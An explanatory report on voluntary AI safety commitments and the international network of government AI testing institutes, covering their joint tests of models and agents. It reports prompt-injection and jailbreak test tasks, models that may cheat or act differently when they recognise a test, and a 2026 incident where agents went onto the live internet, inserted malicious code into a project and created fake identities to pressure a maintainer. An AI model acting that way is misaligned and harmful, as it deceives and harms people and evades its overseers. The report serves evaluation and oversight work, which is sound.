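Companies prefer that their reports not be scored. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring them, participants objected, according to Bogen and colleagues. The companies' position is reasonable, since a score might reward polished writing, and firms could respond by disclosing less or leaving the scheme. Small companies with few staff would probably leave first. Separate rules for the few developers of the most advanced models could avoid this, because inspecting those developers would not burden smaller participants such as the preparatory school.

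The reports may still be useful without inspection. Filling them in forces departments of a large company to share information, and journalists, customers and former employees can check the company's conduct against its written statements. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes risk management across the industry as uneven, so companies can learn from one another.

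### Scoring companies on a national scheme

Researchers have scored in detail the promises companies made under a separate American scheme. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies made these promises to one government, with no link to a summit, but the same scoring method would work for summit promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text. One is whether a company gives access to its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) only to staff who need it. The researchers searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done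 what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent (four indicators). Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores.

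A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. This ambiguity matters most for security, where publishing details might help attackers. Some commitments also fit some signatories poorly, since a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few weights to protect. As with governments' summit scores, a high score may partly reflect what the company was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies publish a report, for instance after six months. The Hiroshima questionnaire comes close to the second recommendation, but the Seoul commitments include neither.

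### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a new declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Cohere) had also signed at Seoul. The other five were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The declaration remained open to others, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI.

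How firmly the signatories committed themselves varies a good deal from one subject to another:

- **Shutdown.** Developers commit to building mechanisms that can stop models they control, including during training and internal use. This is the firmest promise in the text.
- **Outside testing.** Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company could refuse a test and still claim to have kept its word.
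- **Published results.** Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.
- **Incident alerts.** Signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not create one.
- **Whistleblowers.** Governments commit to offering confidential channels for people who report serious risks.

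The declaration has no deadlines, and no organization will report on whether signatories have kept it. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not list which companies had fulfilled them. The common format for test results is probably its most promising part, because shared measurement kept the Versailles materials project going for decades. But the signatories did not decide who would write the format or run the repository.

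*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The article also notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The absences are at least as serious as the wording, because even a demanding text would miss much of frontier AI development if Google, Meta and every Chinese developer stayed out.

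In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further, calling for mandatory testing of frontier models and raising the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Only governments made that appeal, but the Paris text also needed wording that companies would sign. That may explain why testing became optional within two months, though governments could also accept weaker wording among themselves.

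Google did sign another set of promises a few weeks later, as LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting called by King Charles III, and the other companies that accepted them include Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The principles cover subjects such as honesty, human control and the environment, but it was unclear whether they bind the companies in any way. Companies can keep signing new lists of promises, but there is still no one to check the older ones.

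### From promise to law

The central idea of the Seoul commitments, that companies should publish a safety framework, has since entered law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and can show compliance by following a code of practice that asks for a safety framework. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law that December.

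The summit text had at most an indirect influence on these laws. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed at Seoul, so the commitments cannot have shaped it. They could have shaped the code of practice, which experts drafted later and which the Act requires to take account of international approaches. California's legislators noted in the law that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent. Anthropic and OpenAI began adopting such frameworks in 2023, before Seoul. The summit most likely contributed by spreading the practice to more companies, which made it easier for legislators to present a legal duty as normal practice.

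Binding law also influences voluntary reporting. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) reported that companies emphasised in their first Hiroshima reports that EU legislation had informed their approach. A company that has to write a framework for European regulators can reuse it for the OECD with little extra work. Such laws may therefore help to keep the voluntary reports going, much as national privacy laws helped the OECD's 1980 principles last longer.

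*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that Britain, despite hosting a summit, had not yet passed the legislation on frontier AI that the government elected in 2024 had promised. The companies' Seoul promises to Britain therefore had more legal support in California and the EU than in Britain.

The United States government has taken a national approach that falls between a promise and a law. In September 2026 the White House agreed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with major developers, and its AI task force has since set deadlines for four of the promises. Developers are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluation partners by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse reports that the deadlines are binding but that the consequences of missing them are unknown.

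## The network of government AI institutes

Governments would need to measure a model's dangers in the same way before they could agree on common risk thresholds. This work falls mainly to AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Nine countries and the European Union have linked theirs in a network that grew out of the AI summits. Unlike the summits, the network runs joint projects between meetings, which makes it the nearest AI equivalent of VAMAS, the materials project begun in 1982.

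### From Seoul to San Diego

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network started in San Francisco that November with the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). Kenya joined although it had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but did not join, presumably because they had no institute to represent them.

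The members adopted a mission statement rather than a treaty. The launch also brought more than 11 million dollars for research into AI-generated content, but none of that money funded a secretariat.

The two largest partners soon changed their institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. A few months later, the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission toward national security, innovation and American competitiveness (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

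At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement lists the same ten members and mentions no budget, secretariat or legal basis. UK AISI has described the role as one for 2026, and it is unclear who will take over afterwards.

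The network's work has changed less than its name. From the start, its joint tests were meant to improve methods for testing models, not to judge whether a particular model was safe. But its stated purpose has shifted toward helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence.

US involvement has varied. The US institute helped lead the first joint test and contributed to the second. The network released the second test's results in Paris the same week that the United States refused to sign the summit declaration there. The United States was the only member missing from the third test. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 it said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (CAISI, 2026). A narrow technical agenda probably makes it easier for the United States to stay, but it also gives the country, which has the most AI companies of any member, a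 strong influence over the methods.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on the same model, as they describe in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download, so they needed no special access. One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Another, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about short texts, including some that the texts don't answer. The institutes knew that these tests were probably too easy to separate good models from each other. They wanted to find out whether three laboratories would get the same results, and at first their results differed.

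| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Mathematics, after debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. Their experts shared code and output logs and traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. After Singapore corrected its result, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. The British and American scores still differed by slightly more than expected from their margins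 of error.

The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The US institute let the model reason first and refined its detailed instructions over time. The other two used basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples while Britain gave none. The standard deviation between the institutes was 4.7 points on the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. That was more than ten times the margin that either Britain or the United States reported for its own result. Three institutes give only a rough estimate of the spread, but repeating the test inside one institute would clearly not have revealed the problem.

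Debugging could not remove this second gap, because the institutes had measured different things. Britain measured how the model responds to a plain request, while the United States measured something closer to the best it can do. A company choosing software for its staff might want the first number, but a government worried about dangerous abilities would want the second, since a determined user will also refine the instructions.

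The US institute also tested the model in fourteen languages on its own. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had given it worked examples only in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, finished in February 2025, took up that suggestion. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, give the full account. The institutes wanted to know whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English, and whether an AI model can do the grading. They divided the work as follows:

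1. Members translated about 700 prompts into nine languages and checked the translations, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", or attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.
2. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones on their own systems.
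3. A third model graded every response as acceptable or unacceptable.
4. People at each institute graded the responses in one to three languages. Where they disagreed with the grading model, the human grade counted.

People judged 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, averaged across languages. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category.

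The more useful finding for the network was that the grading model disagreed with human graders in more than 5 percent of cases in six of the ten languages, with rates reaching 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. These disagreements arose most often when a model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway, and the grading model judged the response safe because of the warning. In one French example, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the grading model counted the secret as kept.

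The exercise also showed how hard it is to give every institute the same test. Canada's reviewers noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which it treated as protected, made no sense in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Translation can also make the same prompt a slightly different test in each country. The human grades were uneven too, because some languages had very few reviewers and Telugu had only one.

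Britain led a parallel test of Mistral Large's hacking skills, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used one program, UK AISI's Inspect, to run the tests and read the results. They found that this saved time compared with the first exercise, when they had to reconcile their methods afterwards.

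### Testing agents

The network published its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both parts of the exercise.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money or messages. One kind of task asked an agent to post messages from a file, and a safe agent would leave out the one that contained a password. Another kind hid an instruction in material the agent had to read, telling it to send away the user's money. On average, one agent passed 46 percent of the tasks and the other passed 23 percent.

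Pass rates did not always reflect how safely the agents behaved. In Farsi, for example, agents sometimes looked safer than in English because they could not use the translated tools well enough to finish a harmful task. Canada's reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. The two grading models also did worse than in the earlier exercise. They disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

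Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the second part, on hacking tasks, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. They gave two downloadable models 119 tasks from two public sets, allowed ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. The choice of task set had by far the largest effect. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference.

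Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier task set fell by about 39 percent, while the other's hardly changed, probably because the second model's other settings already limited its randomness. Setting two models to the same temperature therefore does not create the same conditions for both. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error, so the members were evidently less careful in their final checks than in their analysis.

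The joint analysis served as pre-standards research by showing that some failures came from the tests rather than the models. On the easier set, a keyword search found signs of faults in the computer environment in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py".

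The later exercises saved effort by mostly dividing the work between institutes instead of having each repeat it. As a result, the first exercise, with three institutes and easy tests, is still the best evidence of how far the institutes' results differ. South Korea and Singapore have since run a joint test by themselves, described in Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, they wanted more realistic tasks because the third exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to misuse them.

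### The first guidance

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and presented its first best-practice document, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. Members wrote the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments. It covers only automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It also assumes that the evaluator uses an existing test. The main recommendations are to:

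- decide why the test is needed and define exactly what it should measure;
- choose a test that still separates strong models from each other, and consider whether the models may have seen the questions in training;
- refine prompts and settings on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another;
- use the same grading criteria for every model, and compare the automated grades with human ones on a sample;
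- begin with small runs, keep full logs, record the model's version, provider and settings, and report the uncertainty.

The guidance also answers the question raised by the 2024 reading test. Evaluators should always grade models the same way, but they may prompt them differently if the aim is to measure the best each can do. They then have to document every change they make.

Separate sets of questions prevent an evaluator from tuning the prompts until the model happens to do well on the questions that count. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests two to five questions for first trials, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Scoring the model on fewer questions makes the result less precise. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the evaluator keeps 95 for the end. If the model answers 80 percent correctly, the standard error is about 4 points, compared with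 2 points if all 400 counted. That uncertainty could easily hide the remaining gap between the British and American mathematics results. An evaluator with a very large test can keep more questions for the end.

The guidance warns that models may cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online, and that they may behave differently if they recognise a test. It recommends reading the models' full output, because an average score does not reveal either problem.

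The document's omissions limit its use for safety. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also does not explain how to interpret results, as the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) points out. Testing for the severe risks that the Seoul ministers named would require most of the missing methods. UK AISI says the network will next work on more guidance, particularly on agents.

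Members have also published papers on questions the guidance leaves open. Singapore's covers testing whole products instead of the models inside them, and France's covers what to test first when money and time are short. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's aims and methods while withholding details that could help attackers.

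### Compared with the Versailles materials project

| | VAMAS | AI institute network |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | Memorandum of understanding, first signatures in 1986 | Mission statement, 2024 |
| Budget | No common fund; members pay for their own work | No common fund announced; members appear to pay for their own work |
| Common samples | Physical materials, as similar as possible | Public question sets, translated prompts and downloadable models |
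| Route to a standards body | Agreements with ISO and IEC | None announced |
| New members | Unanimous consent, usually after a period as observer | No procedure announced; the same ten members since the launch |
| Secretariat | British and American laboratories take turns | Britain coordinates in 2026 |

VAMAS also had no signed memorandum at this age, so the AI network's lack of one is not yet a bad sign. But VAMAS members had at least drafted terms, including a rule for leaving, and nothing similar is publicly known for the AI network. If no such terms exist, a new government can let its institute drop out without breaking any agreement.

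The lack of a common budget is even less worrying, since VAMAS has lasted without one. The AI institutes also have a practical reason to cooperate, because few of them could have tested models in ten languages on their own. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several institutes, including the American one, use Britain's Inspect program, and that it could become the industry's standard tool. Sharing a program removes one source of differences between laboratories, which is part of what shared samples do in materials research.

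The larger gap is the lack of a clear route to a standard. UK AISI mentions coordination with standards bodies only in general terms. The network's guidance builds mainly on a draft by NIST, the American measurement institute that houses CAISI and helps to run VAMAS. NIST's experience helps the network, but the guidance depends heavily on one member's text.

European law could offer another route, though so far this is only a possibility. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. If companies follow the network's guidance to do this, its methods would gain practical force without ISO. The OECD's laboratory rules spread in a similar way, through national regulations.

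Membership is also harder to judge. India has an institute but is not in the network, and Germany will soon have one. How the network treats these two countries will show whether it has a rule for admitting members.

### Why AI models are harder to compare

Laboratories can repeat a doubtful measurement on a ceramic bar because the bar stays the same for years, but AI models change within months. The models in the first two exercises were already old when Vij and colleagues' full report appeared on a research archive in January 2026, almost a year after the tests. Even a model that keeps its name may change, because different providers can run it with different settings and abilities, so the network's guidance tells evaluators to record the provider. The network has good reason to concentrate on methods, which can outlast the models, but a test has to be replaced once most models pass it.

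Companies also control access to the most important models. Anyone can download most of the models tested in the joint exercises, though the third exercise included a few unnamed models that developers do not offer for download. A materials laboratory can usually buy what it wants to test, but an institute needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

Results can also bear on national security. VAMAS participants gain from publishing everything, but a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help attackers. Canada's paper accepts this limit on publication. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which score belonged to which, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs, so outsiders cannot fully check the results.

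Finally, China belongs to VAMAS but not to the network. Australia ran a Mandarin test and Canada reviewed the Cantonese one, but the joint tests did not include the laboratories that test Chinese models. Even perfect agreement among the ten members would therefore leave out one of the two leading AI powers.

### What the institutes can demand

Most members of the network depend on cooperation they cannot enforce, which limits the network's strength. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Companies have usually cooperated, and the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In September 2026, however, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17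 days, but the episode showed that another government could interrupt its work without breaking any agreement within the network.

Dependence on companies may also affect what an institute says. Wählisch argues that strong criticism of a developer could endanger future access. Companies can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found. If UK AISI finds a dangerous ability, it can't order a company to delay the release or improve the safeguards. The EU's AI Office is the main exception among the members, because it belongs to the European Commission, which can fine companies under the AI Act.

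The institutes themselves need oversight. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. Staff had given the agents internet access and did not monitor them while they worked. The institute discovered the incident itself, published it and set out to change its procedures, which let the other members learn from it. But it was a serious failure for an organisation whose job is to make such systems safer.

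A government can also change its institute's purpose, as the United States did in 2025. CAISI kept working on measurement and stayed in the network, but a centre with a mandate for national competitiveness may choose different risks to study, and its partners have no say in that.

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, which will study the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with foreign partners on common standards. Four cities are competing to host it. The digital industry association Bitkom wants it to study only threats to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment and health care too. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. As of September, the government had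 not settled which authority could order a company to act if the institute found a serious risk.
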